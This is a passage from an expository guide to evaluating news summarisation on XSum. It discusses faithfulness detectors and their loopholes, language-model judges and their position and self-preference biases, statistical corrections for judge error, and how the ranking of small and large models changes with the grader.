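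Retrieval helped small models even more. On Maynez and colleagues' XSum labels, Llama3-8B scored 0.25 without retrieval and 0.48 with it, ahead of GPT-4o's 0.45 under the same method. So a small model with a good procedure can outperform a larger one, at least at separating true additions from false ones.

### Why XSum is hard for detectors

XSum summaries use very different wording from their articles. Detectors trained on summaries with a lot of copied text can do badly on them because they may have learned to treat unfamiliar wording as a sign of error. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* reports an extreme case. A simple classifier that used signals from inside a language model learned to spot errors in CNN summaries, but its balanced accuracy on XSum was 44.2%, which is worse than guessing.

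The other difficulty is that models learned from XSum's references to add background facts. An entailment model cannot tell a correct date from an invented one if the article contains neither. Maynez and colleagues' entailment model classed 47.2% of the BBC's reference sentences as neutral, a larger share than for any summarisation model, and only 20.0% as contradictory, the lowest share. A grader that reports only "entailed" or "not entailed" would group the journalists' true additions with contradictions.

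Large language models tend to make the opposite mistake. Like GPT-4o on FHSumBench, the models in Ding and colleagues' test mostly labelled sentences that depended on outside knowledge as faithful. If a summary correctly gives 2016 as the year of the London election but the article doesn't, a small entailment model will probably fail the summary, while a large model may pass it without flagging the year as an addition. The small model is right only if the rule forbids true additions. Researchers therefore need to choose the rule before they choose the detector, and to check a sample of additions by hand.

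Annotators could also check only the sentences a model is unsure about. Ding and colleagues asked GPT-5 to separate sentences the article states outright from those it only implies. When they accepted only its confident verdicts, they could cover more than 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of the accepted sentences were hallucinated.

### A copied sentence always passes

Even a perfect faithfulness detector has a loophole, because an article supports every sentence in it. A model that copies one at random will pass. Xu and colleagues found something close to this in their study of small models. They checked the summaries with HHEM-2.1-Open, a detector based on a fine-tuned T5 model, counting a summary as consistent with its article if it scored at least 0.5. The table shows some of their results on XSum, beside the average BERTScore against their two sets of model-written references:

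| Model | Marked consistent (%) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus-Large (568M) | 99.6 | 61.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B, no instruction tuning | 98.8 | 66.0 |
| Phi3-Mini (3.8B) | 96.0 | 74.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 93.2 | 74.9 |

Pegasus-Large ranked first of 21 models for consistency and 17th for BERTScore. Xu and colleagues explain that it often copies sentences from the article, which keeps it consistent but sometimes makes it miss key information. Someone who looked only at consistency would choose Pegasus-Large over models that write much better summaries.

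Imperfect detectors can make the loophole worse, since they usually verify text close to the article's wording more easily than a paraphrase. Suppose model P paraphrases freely and 90% of its summaries are faithful, while model C stays close to the article's wording and only 80% are faithful. The detector rejects 75% of unfaithful summaries from either model, but it passes 95% of C's faithful summaries and only 75% of P's, because C's are easier to match. P then scores 70%, while C scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 81% despite being less faithful.

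Vague summaries also pass faithfulness checks. "A politician hopes to become mayor of London" is faithful to the Goldsmith article, but it leaves out who he is and that he has just won the nomination. A model that learned to maximise its faithfulness score could produce sentences like this for every article, and faithfulness detectors would not flag them.

A relevance grade closes both gaps, because a copied or vague sentence that misses the main point gets a low mark. Researchers who need a single verdict can require a summary to pass on both faithfulness and relevance. If 99% of a copying model's summaries are faithful but only 60% are relevant, between 59% and 60% pass both tests. If another model's rates are 93% and 90%, between 83% and 90% of its summaries pass both, so it ranks higher despite its lower faithfulness score.

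## Use a language model as the judge

A judge model can grade relevance, which a faithfulness detector can't, because changing the prompt changes the criterion. It needs no reference summary and costs far less than human raters. But its judgments can also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which of two summaries comes first in the prompt, so it needs careful setup.

### Choose the format

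A judge can score one summary at a time, choose the better of two, or rank several at once. Comparing five models on 500 articles takes 2,500 calls to the judge if it scores each summary separately. Pairwise comparison takes 10,000 calls, because five models make ten pairs and the judge should see each pair in both orders. Ranking takes only 500 calls, but five summaries can appear in 120 orders, which is too many to try.

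Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, cite earlier work in which pairwise choices were more stable than scores and closer to people's preferences. The choices can still contradict each other, for example if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also don't measure absolute quality, since a model could win 80% of its comparisons and still invent a fact in half its summaries. On XSum, a pass-or-fail verdict on each summary therefore suits faithfulness, while pairwise choice suits relevance because many good summaries would get the same relevance score.

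### Decide what the judge reads

To grade faithfulness, the judge should be given the article and the summary but not the BBC's reference summary. If the prompt included the reference for the Goldsmith article, a judge might accept "2016" in a summary because that year appears in the reference, even though the article never mentions it.

When grading relevance, a reference summary can help a weak judge identify the article's main point. But it also biases the grade towards one journalist's choice of facts, which is the main fault of reference-based scores. A judge that can identify the main point from the article alone doesn't need a reference. XSum articles are short enough for even a small judge to read in full.

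### Ask about one criterion at a time

As with human raters, one overall verdict would mix fluency with content. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, gave their judges the article, the summary and the definition of a single criterion, and asked for one number from 1 to 5. A similar prompt for faithfulness on XSum could read:

> Read the news article and the one-sentence summary. Decide only whether the article supports the summary. Ignore style and importance.
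>
> Answer PASS if the article states or clearly implies everything in the summary. Answer FAIL if the summary contains a name, number, date, place or claim that the article does not support, even if you know it to be true. Basic geography counts as implied, so an article about Lisbon supports "Portugal".
>
> Article: (article text)
>
> Summary: (summary text)
>
> Reply with one word, PASS or FAIL.

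The prompt includes the words "even if you know that detail to be true" because large models tend to overlook added details that are true. For relevance, the instruction would be "Which summary better gives the main point of the article? Ignore style and length", followed by two summaries and a request to answer 1 or 2.

Weak judges can be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had judges mark answers to questions with an answer key. An instruction to be lenient cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 76.6% but barely affected Qwen3-14B. Models can also copy sample questions from the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo often did this when Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, asked it to write questions about BBC summaries, even when the samples had nothing to do with the summary.

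The judge can reason before answering or give its verdict immediately. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, 8 of 13 judges did better with an immediate verdict on mathematics, while 8 of 13 did better with reasoning on common-sense and general questions. Checking a summary is probably closer to answering common-sense and general questions, but both methods are easy to try on a sample.

### Show each pair in both orders

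*Blind to the Human Touch* provides evidence on how the order of two summaries affects a judge's choice. It collected over 94,000 judgements from nine judges with 1B to 12B parameters. Its articles came from CNN/Daily Mail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles, not from XSum. To limit the influence of length, the researchers kept 562 articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words and asked five models for summaries of about 100 words. Each judge then read an article and chose between the human summary and a model's, once in each order. A choice counted only if the judge made it both times. Otherwise, the researchers recorded a tie and noted which position the judge had favoured.

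The larger judges, such as the 12B Gemma 3, tended to choose the last summary, while the smaller ones, such as the 7B Mistral, tended to choose the first. This position bias was most common when the two summaries had similar wording. That is a concern for XSum, where two models often write nearly the same sentence about the same event.

Suppose a judge picks the small model's summary in 30 of 100 pairs and the large model's in another 30, regardless of order, and picks whichever summary comes last in the remaining 40. If the large model's summary always comes last, the large model wins 70 to 30. If the judge sees each pair in both orders and a split decision counts as a tie, each model wins 30 pairs and the other 40 are ties.

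Some judges give a probability instead of a choice. Qian and colleagues average the two orders:

probability that A is better = ½ × [P(A chosen when A is first) + 1 − P(B chosen when B is first)]

If a judge gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first, A's average is ½ × (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.60.

### Preference for model-written summaries

The judges in *Blind to the Human Touch* rarely chose the human summary, whichever summary came first. Every judge except the smallest, the 1B Gemma 3, favored the model's summary more strongly the less it overlapped with the human one. The researchers measured overlap by averaging ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and two versions of BLEU, a similar word-matching score from machine translation. The models' own summaries all scored below 0.55, so the researchers also had models rephrase some human summaries to get closer matches. The Mistral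 judge chose the model's version less than 25% of the time once the overlap passed 0.5.

Without human ratings of these summaries, it is unclear how many of the judges' choices were mistakes. The original CNN/Daily Mail summaries are not especially good, and people have also preferred model-written ones. But the judges favoured even a 1B model's summaries, so quality alone is less likely to explain their choices.

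Judges could also be biased when XSum researchers compare two models, even though neither summary is human-written. If judges give higher scores to the usual style of language models, they would favour a prompted model over one fine-tuned on the BBC's sentences, the reverse of ROUGE's bias. *Blind to the Human Touch* didn't test this.

### Keep a model from judging its own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested whether judges recognise their own summaries on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and whether they prefer them. It also fine-tuned judges to recognise their own XSum summaries. When the number of training examples increased from two to 500, one judge's recognition score rose from 0.63 to 0.90 and its preference score rose from 0.62 to 0.90. With the same increase, Llama-2-7B's recognition score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its preference score fell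 from 0.74 to 0.49. The two scores moved together in both cases, which suggests that recognition and preference are linked.

A judge may also choose its own summary because that summary is better, or because the comparison is hard and the judge is guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations from self-preference. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when an independent standard rated that answer below a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

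They applied this test to four earlier experiments, including the one on XSum, and about half of the reported results remained statistically significant. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's equally poor answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
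| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The 0.5B judge picked its own answer half the time when that answer was worse, but it picked other models' worse answers about as often, so it was probably guessing. The 32B judge made this error much less often, and about half of those cases came from self-preference. At least in this model family, a strong judge is therefore more accurate overall but more biased toward its own answers.

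The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison. If that isn't possible, researchers can leave each model's verdicts on its own summaries out of the ranking. Those verdicts can still help measure self-preference. Liu and colleagues could study it because their competing models also served as judges.

### Test the judge on human-rated summaries

Before using a judge, researchers should run it on summaries that people have already rated. For XSum, they can use Maynez and colleagues' faithfulness labels or Zhang and colleagues' ratings. Most published tests of judges instead use the SummEval ratings, which cover 1,600 longer summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles.

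Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges on SummEval. For 12 of them, the table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A dash means the study had no judge of that size.

| Family | Under 2B | 3B to 4B | 7B to 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – |
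| Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | – | 0.38 | – | 0.52 |

Bigger judges generally agree more with people, but the gains can be small. In the Qwen3 family, the correlation nearly doubled from 1.7B to 4B but rose by only 0.06 from 4B to 14B. The model family matters too, since the 4B Qwen3 did better than the 8B Llama.

A judge can rank summaries fairly well and still give scores far from the human ones. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, another 14B judge, had a correlation of 0.49, but its root-mean-square error was about 1.5 points on the five-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B ranked summaries less well but had an error of 1.0. A score of 4 could represent different summary quality depending on the judge, so researchers should use the human-rated sample to set the pass mark for each one.

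Cong and colleagues tested 17 open judges with 0.8B to 14B parameters on the same summaries. They used a statistical model to separate each summary's quality from the strictness of its raters, then compared the quality estimates from people with those from the judges. The correlation was 0.37 with all judges and raters, 0.41 without the judges below 7B, and 0.69 when the crowd workers were also left out and only experts remained. The choice of human raters can therefore matter more than the size of the judge.

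The judges had particular trouble with consistency (faithfulness). Cong and colleagues called a case hard if the raters' scores were unusually far from the statistical model's predictions. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% were hard for people. The number of digits and negations in a summary helped to predict which consistency cases were easy for people but hard for the judges. If the same holds on XSum, human checks should start with summaries that contain digits or negations.

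Neither study included judges above 14B, so the strongest current models may agree with people better than these figures suggest.

Gilhuly and Shahzad proposed a check on the judge that needs no human ratings. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote yes-or-no questions and an answer key for each summary, then later answered the same questions from the summary. If its answers don't match the key, the judge or the prompt is unreliable. This is a useful first test, but it doesn't show whether the judge understands the article, so it can't replace the human-rated sample.

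### Combine several judges

Researchers can also use a jury of several judges and average their verdicts, but an average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Qian and colleagues' method, BT-σ, estimates the quality of the summaries and the reliability of the judges together, without human labels. It assumes that judge k prefers summary A to summary B with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/σ_k))

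Here s_A and s_B are the qualities of the two summaries, and σ_k describes how noisy judge k is. If A is better by 1 unit, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with σ = 4 only 56% of the time. A computer finds the values of s and σ that best fit all the comparisons. Judges that often contradict themselves get a high σ and so have less influence.

With eight judges on SummEval, the correlation with human ratings was 0.452 for simple averaging, 0.494 for a model that fits one consistent ranking and weights the judges equally, and 0.505 for the same model with reliability weights. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the ranking. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504, so the jury's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which judge is best.

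Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a very similar method in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. Their simulations show that when all judges are weighted equally, more comparisons narrow the confidence intervals without removing the bias, so a wrong ranking can look more certain. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, weighting judges by reliability instead of equally moved GPT-4 from third, behind two Claude models, to first. It also raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 were effectively tied for first, with scores of 0.728 and 0.725 and almost identical confidence intervals.

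Weighting can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. If six of eight judges consistently prefer longer summaries, the method will treat them as reliable. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of simple voting. In Laddha and colleagues' tests on questions with answer keys, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. When judges debated, they were less accurate than the best judge among them, possibly because judges that had been right switched to another judge's confident but wrong verdict.

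### How judge errors create a gap between equal models

Even a judge with a good average can rank two models wrongly if it makes different mistakes on each. Suppose a small and a large model both write faithful summaries 85% of the time. The small model's errors are clumsy, such as a garbled name, and the judge misses only 10% of them. The large model's errors are fluent and plausible, and the judge misses 40%. It passes 95% of faithful summaries from either model. The pass rates are then:

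small model: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 82.3%

large model: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 86.8%

The large model appears to be 4.5 points better, but the whole difference comes from errors the judge missed. Grading more articles wouldn't correct this. The small model would have to be faithful about 90.3% of the time to match the large model's pass rate.

### Correct the pass rate

If researchers know how often the judge is wrong, they can work back to the true rate. Two quantities describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of faithful summaries it passes, and specificity is the share of unfaithful summaries it fails. The observed pass rate is

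observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. In the example, the judge's specificity is 0.90 for the small model and 0.60 for the large one. With the unrounded pass rates, the corrected values are:

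small model: (0.8225 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.85

large model: (0.8675 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.85

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of summaries that the judge has also graded. In this example, doing this once and using the same values for every model makes the error worse. Using the average specificity of 0.75 for both models gives corrected rates of 81.8% and 88.2%, which widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 6.4.

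Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions that have an answer key, so the models' true accuracies were known. Gemma's was 4.8 points higher. But one judge, Mistral Large, often passed Gemma's wrong answers and failed many of its right ones, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. With separate human labels for each model, the PPI++ method put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points, far more than the true gap. Fiedler advises caution with any estimate when the judge is this poor.

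Separate corrections also need many labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a corrected rate, the square of its standard error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n summaries, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. People have labelled m₁ summaries as faithful and m₀ as unfaithful. Suppose the judge grades summaries of all 11,334 XSum test articles and people label 200 summaries from each model, 170 as faithful and 30 as unfaithful. The 95% margin of error is then about 4 points for the small model and 7 for the large one. For the difference between them it is about 8 points, which is too wide to detect a true gap of 4.5 points.

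Ignoring the judge and comparing the human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points, slightly better than the corrected verdicts. PPI++ combines the two sources:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all summaries − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The method chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In this example, PPI++ would reduce the margin for the difference to about 5 points. Detecting smaller gaps requires more human labels, a better judge, or both.

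## See how the order of small and large models changes with the grader

Four studies have graded small and large models on BBC articles, and in each, changing the grader reverses the order of at least one pair of models. The models date from 2020 to 2024, so their scores help little in choosing a model now. The reversals still matter because researchers use the same kinds of grader today.

### Human ratings of GPT-3

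Zhang and colleagues had people rate three sizes of GPT-3, each with and without instruction tuning. OpenAI had not published full details of the tuned versions, so the researchers inferred their sizes from the product names. With only an instruction in the prompt, the ratings on XSum were:

| Model, no examples | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
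| Untuned 350M | 0.26 | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| Untuned 6.7B | 0.77 | 3.16 | 3.39 |
| Untuned 175B | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Tuned 350M (Ada) | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Tuned 6.7B (Curie) | 0.96 | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Tuned 175B (Davinci) | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The tuned 350M model beat the untuned 175B model, which is 500 times its size, on coherence (3.90 to 2.78) and relevance (3.87 to 3.52). Their faithfulness scores were about the same, since 0.81 and 0.80 differ by only about three votes out of 300. Faithfulness scores alone would therefore not have shown the small model's advantage. The 175B model often ignored the instruction and wrote irrelevant text, which lowered its coherence and relevance scores more than its faithfulness score.

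Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning matters more than size. That holds for the pair above, but size also mattered. Among the untuned models, going from 350M to 175B raised relevance by 1.62 points, while tuning the 175B model raised it by 0.76. Among the tuned models, going from 350M to 6.7B raised faithfulness by 0.15 and relevance by 0.47, but going from 6.7B to 175B made almost no difference. Tuning may also have done more than teach the models to follow requests, since Zhang and colleagues suggest that the summaries in the tuning data could partly explain its success.

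The order changes again when the prompt contains five XSum articles with their reference summaries. (The untuned 350M model is missing here because it kept producing empty outputs.)

| Model, five examples | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 6.7B | 0.75 | 4.19 | 3.36 |
| Untuned 175B | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
| Tuned 350M | 0.63 | 3.54 | 3.07 |
| Tuned 6.7B | 0.85 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
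| Tuned 175B | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The tuned 6.7B model is more faithful than the tuned 175B model (0.85 vs. 0.77) but less coherent (4.28 vs. 4.83) and less relevant. The same is true of the untuned 6.7B and 175B models.

The larger models were probably better at imitating both the smooth style of the examples and their unsupported facts. The five examples raised the tuned 175B model's coherence by 0.42 and lowered its faithfulness by 0.20. For the tuned 6.7B model, coherence stayed the same and faithfulness fell by 0.11. The tuned 350M model doesn't fit this explanation, because it got worse on all three scales. Perhaps it handled the longer prompt poorly.

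Picking a single winner requires deciding how much faithfulness counts. With coherence and relevance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the tuned 6.7B model averages 0.79 over the three ratings and the tuned 175B model averages 0.85. If coherence and relevance share the remaining weight equally, the smaller model scores higher once faithfulness carries more than about 63% of the total. That is a high weight, but it could be reasonable for a news service that considers false sentences worse than clumsy ones.

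### A large model that lost on ROUGE and won with readers

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports a much bigger reversal. It compares an instruction-tuned 175B GPT-3, given a one-sentence instruction, with BRIO and PEGASUS, two models fine-tuned on XSum with fewer than 600M parameters each. It also includes T0, a prompted model whose multitask training had included XSum.

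Goyal and colleagues sampled 500 articles from XSum's test set for the automatic scores. For the human preferences, they collected 100 new BBC articles from 2022, because the older ones might have been in GPT-3's training data. For each article, three British residents compared the summaries by BRIO, T0 and GPT-3 and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers gave them no definition of quality, but asked them to think of what they would like to see while browsing the web.

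| Grader | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 49.66 | 44.20 | 28.78 |
| ROUGE-2 | 25.97 | 20.72 | 7.64 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.04 | 35.84 | 20.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| Readers' choice as best (%) | 20 | 30 | 57 |
| Readers' choice as worst (%) | 56 | 29 | 15 |

The readers ranked the models in exactly the reverse order of ROUGE and BERTScore. Goyal and colleagues report that GPT-3 trailed by about 7 ROUGE-L points on average, but the gap varied widely by dataset. GPT-3 was 6.7 points behind BRIO on CNN articles, 11.1 behind on the Daily Mail and 20.4 behind on XSum. PEGASUS, which the readers did not judge, also scored 39.63 on XSum. GPT-3's three ROUGE scores are slightly below those for copying the best-matching sentence from each article.

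One of the new articles reported another delay to a school campus in Omagh, Northern Ireland. GPT-3 wrote that the campus "is facing another delay", a phrase from the article's first sentence. BRIO wrote that the opening "has been delayed to September 2026" and placed it in "Omagh, County Tyrone". Both summaries are decent, but BRIO's is closer to the style of the BBC introductions that ROUGE uses as references. Across the 100 articles, 24.6% of the words in BRIO's summaries were missing from the article, compared with 16.4% for GPT-3. About 36% of the words in BBC references are new, so GPT-3 loses matches by reusing the article's wording. GPT-3's sentences were also longer, at about 28 words compared with 20.

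When readers chose BRIO's summary as the worst, they most often complained of misleading or incorrect information. The test caused some of these problems, because BRIO was trained on articles without their opening sentence but was tested on complete ones. For about 30% of the complete articles, it produced poor output such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these summaries with another of BRIO's candidates, or removed the article's opening sentence and ran the model again, which often led to factual errors. The ROUGE scores come from articles in the format BRIO was trained on, so the change of format could explain part of the reversal.

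Zhang and colleagues' ratings help rule that out as the whole explanation, because their raters judged summaries of articles in XSum's format. The tuned 175B GPT-3, given no examples, still beat BRIO by 0.97 to 0.58 on faithfulness and 4.28 to 3.89 on relevance. BRIO scored higher only on coherence, 4.68 to 4.41.

The readers in the 2022 study often disagreed. GPT-3's summary was the unanimous choice of the three readers for fewer than 30% of the articles, and more than 60% had at least one reader who chose T0's. The 57% is therefore a majority preference and doesn't mean that GPT-3's summary was clearly better for every article.

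ROUGE agrees better with human ratings when the models are of the same kind. On CNN/Daily Mail, Zhang and colleagues found that it overrated the fine-tuned models as a group. But when two prompted models differed by more than 5 ROUGE-L points, the higher-scoring one usually had better human ratings too.

### Source-based graders on the same summaries

Goyal and colleagues also tried seven metrics that need no reference. Two measured general quality, and five checked facts against the article using entailment or question answering. None of the seven reproduced the readers' order on both CNN and XSum, so the researchers concluded that these metrics were unreliable too.

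On XSum alone the result is much better than that conclusion suggests. Six of the seven put GPT-3 first, T0 second and BRIO third, as the readers had. These are three of them:

| Metric on XSum | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE (entailment) | 0.304 | 0.339 | 0.637 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 1.86 | 2.03 | 2.95 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 0.831 | 0.796 | 0.806 |

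QuestEval was the exception and ranked BRIO first. Switching from QuestEval to QAFactEval, another question-answering metric, would therefore move the 175B model from second place to first.

The six correct rankings may be partly due to luck. Goyal and colleagues noticed that these metrics tended to score summaries with more new wording lower. On XSum, GPT-3 used the least new wording of the three models, so a metric that only rewarded copying would also have put it first. On the CNN articles, BRIO copied the most instead. None of the seven metrics matched the readers' order there, and only one put GPT-3 first. DAE and FactCC, two of the metrics, were also trained on reference summaries as examples of correct text, so even a grader that needs no reference can be biased towards the old style.

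### How much fine-tuning is worth

GPT-3 differed from BRIO in size and training, so Goyal and colleagues' comparison can't separate their effects. Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023) come closer in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, where they tested two sizes of Google's PaLM with and without fine-tuning. They used a version of XSum with about 23,000 training articles and 1,200 test articles. They prompted the models that weren't fine-tuned with a short instruction and one randomly chosen example.

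| Model | Size | Preparation | BLEURT | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137B | One example | 28.2 | 10.0 |
| PaLM | 8B | One example | 43.0 | 19.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | One example | 46.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175B | One example | 53.4 | 34.0 |
| PaLM | 8B | Fine-tuned | 51.0 | 31.4 |
| mT5 | 11B | Fine-tuned | 53.2 | 33.2 |
| PaLM | 540B | Fine-tuned | 55.5 | 36.5 |
| T5 | 11B | Fine-tuned | 56.4 | 36.5 |
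| LongT5 | 3B | Fine-tuned | 56.4 | 36.0 |

With one example, PaLM 540B scored 46.9 on BLEURT, below both the fine-tuned 11B T5 (56.4) and the fine-tuned 8B PaLM (51.0). Fine-tuning raised the score by 8.0 points for the 8B PaLM and 8.6 for the 540B. That is about twice the gain from making PaLM 67 times larger, which was 3.9 points with one example and 4.5 after fine-tuning.

This happens because fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the BBC's actual sentence for each training article more probable, word by word. Over thousands of examples, the model learns the length and style that BLEURT and ROUGE score highly, whether or not a reader would value them. A single example in the prompt conveys much less of the style.

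Among the fine-tuned models, which have all learned the style of the reference summaries, size explains little of the difference in scores. LongT5, with 3B parameters, scored higher than PaLM 540B on BLEURT (56.4 to 55.5) but lower on ROUGE-L (36.0 to 36.5), so the order changes even between two reference-based graders. Gaps this small could come from how the models chose words. T5 and LongT5 used beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and returns the most probable one, whereas PaLM drew each word at random from its ten most likely choices.

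GPT-3.5, given one example, beat the fine-tuned 8B PaLM on both measures, so training on XSum references wasn't the only way to score well. The version tested was a base model without instruction tuning, and it may have been especially good at copying the style of an example. Its training data may also have included XSum articles, a possibility the paper raises for all such models.

The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred T5's sentences to the prompted PaLM's. Maynez and colleagues call human evaluation vital for comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones. Given how readers judged BRIO, T5's lead of almost ten points is weak evidence that it wrote better summaries.

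### Small models graded on similarity and consistency

Xu and colleagues avoided the BBC's style by scoring small models against references that large models had written. They also checked the summaries with a detector, HHEM-2.1-Open. Some of their XSum results, with BERTScore averaged over the two sets of references, are:

| Model | Instruction tuning | BERTScore | Marked consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
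| Llama3.2-1B | No | 62.4 | 97.6 |
| Llama3.2-1B-Ins | Yes | 72.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | No | 66.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | Yes | 74.9 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | No | 70.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | No | 59.6 | 91.2 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | No | 60.1 | 83.2 |

The tuned 3B Llama scored 12.5 BERTScore points higher than the untuned 1B Llama but lower on consistency, 93.2% to 97.6%. The other two Llama rows show that the order changes because of instruction tuning, not size. Tuning raises BERTScore by about 9 or 10 points and lowers consistency by more than 5 points at either size. When both models are tuned or both are untuned, the 3B model scores higher on both graders.

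Xu and colleagues looked at samples and found that the untuned Llama models included too many details, while the tuned ones wrote more general summaries. Detectors are less accurate on reworded text, so the drop in consistency could be partly real and partly due to detector error.

The two GPT-Neo models, from 2021, differ only in size, and their order changes with the grader. The larger one scores half a point higher on BERTScore but 8 percentage points lower on consistency. Both write poor summaries, so few people would have had to choose between them.

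Human ratings are also available for one pair, Qwen2-0.5B and the untuned Llama3.2-3B. Qwen2-0.5B is about a sixth of the size, but it scored higher on BERTScore. It scored lower on consistency, with 93.0% to Llama's 98.8%. In a small human evaluation on newer BBC articles, all six annotators gave Qwen2-0.5B a higher average for relevance, and it scored 3.17 overall to Llama's 2.08. BERTScore therefore ranked the two models in the same order as the annotators did for relevance, while the consistency check gave a higher score to the model whose summaries they found less useful.

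These results also limit how far Zhang and colleagues' finding about instruction tuning applies. Tuning made a large difference to the Llama models but almost none to the BERTScores of the Qwen2 and InternLM2 models. On XSum, Qwen2-1.5B scored 72.5 without tuning and 72.6 with it. By 2024, developers may have been including examples of requests and answers in pretraining, which would make an "untuned" model from that year different from the untuned GPT-3.

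### Did 3B models really match 70B ones?

Xu and colleagues' most striking conclusion is that the best models with 3B to 4B parameters match 70B models at summarising news. They based it on BBC articles from early 2024 instead of XSum, and on references by Llama2-70B-Chat alone:

| Model | Size | BERTScore | Marked consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-Mini | 3.8B | 73.72 | 97.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 3.2B | 74.95 | 95.6 |
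| Mistral-7B-Ins | 7B | 74.32 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Ins | 7B | 74.71 | 95.6 |
| Llama3-70B-Ins | 70B | 76.06 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-Ins | 72B | 73.78 | 98.4 |

On BERTScore, the 3B Llama is 1.2 points ahead of the 72B Qwen2 and 1.1 behind the 70B Llama, so "match" is a fair description. But the two models with the lowest BERTScores in the table have the highest consistency. Qwen2-72B ranks first on consistency, followed by Phi3-Mini, another model in the 3B to 4B range.

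A similarity score can't show that a model is better than the author of the reference. Suppose a story has four important facts and the reference contains three of them. If each fact counts as one match, a summary with the same three facts has an F1 of 1. A summary with all four is more complete, but its precision is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86. If the 70B models in the table summarise better than the older Llama2-70B did, some of their advantage will not raise their scores, or will even lower them.

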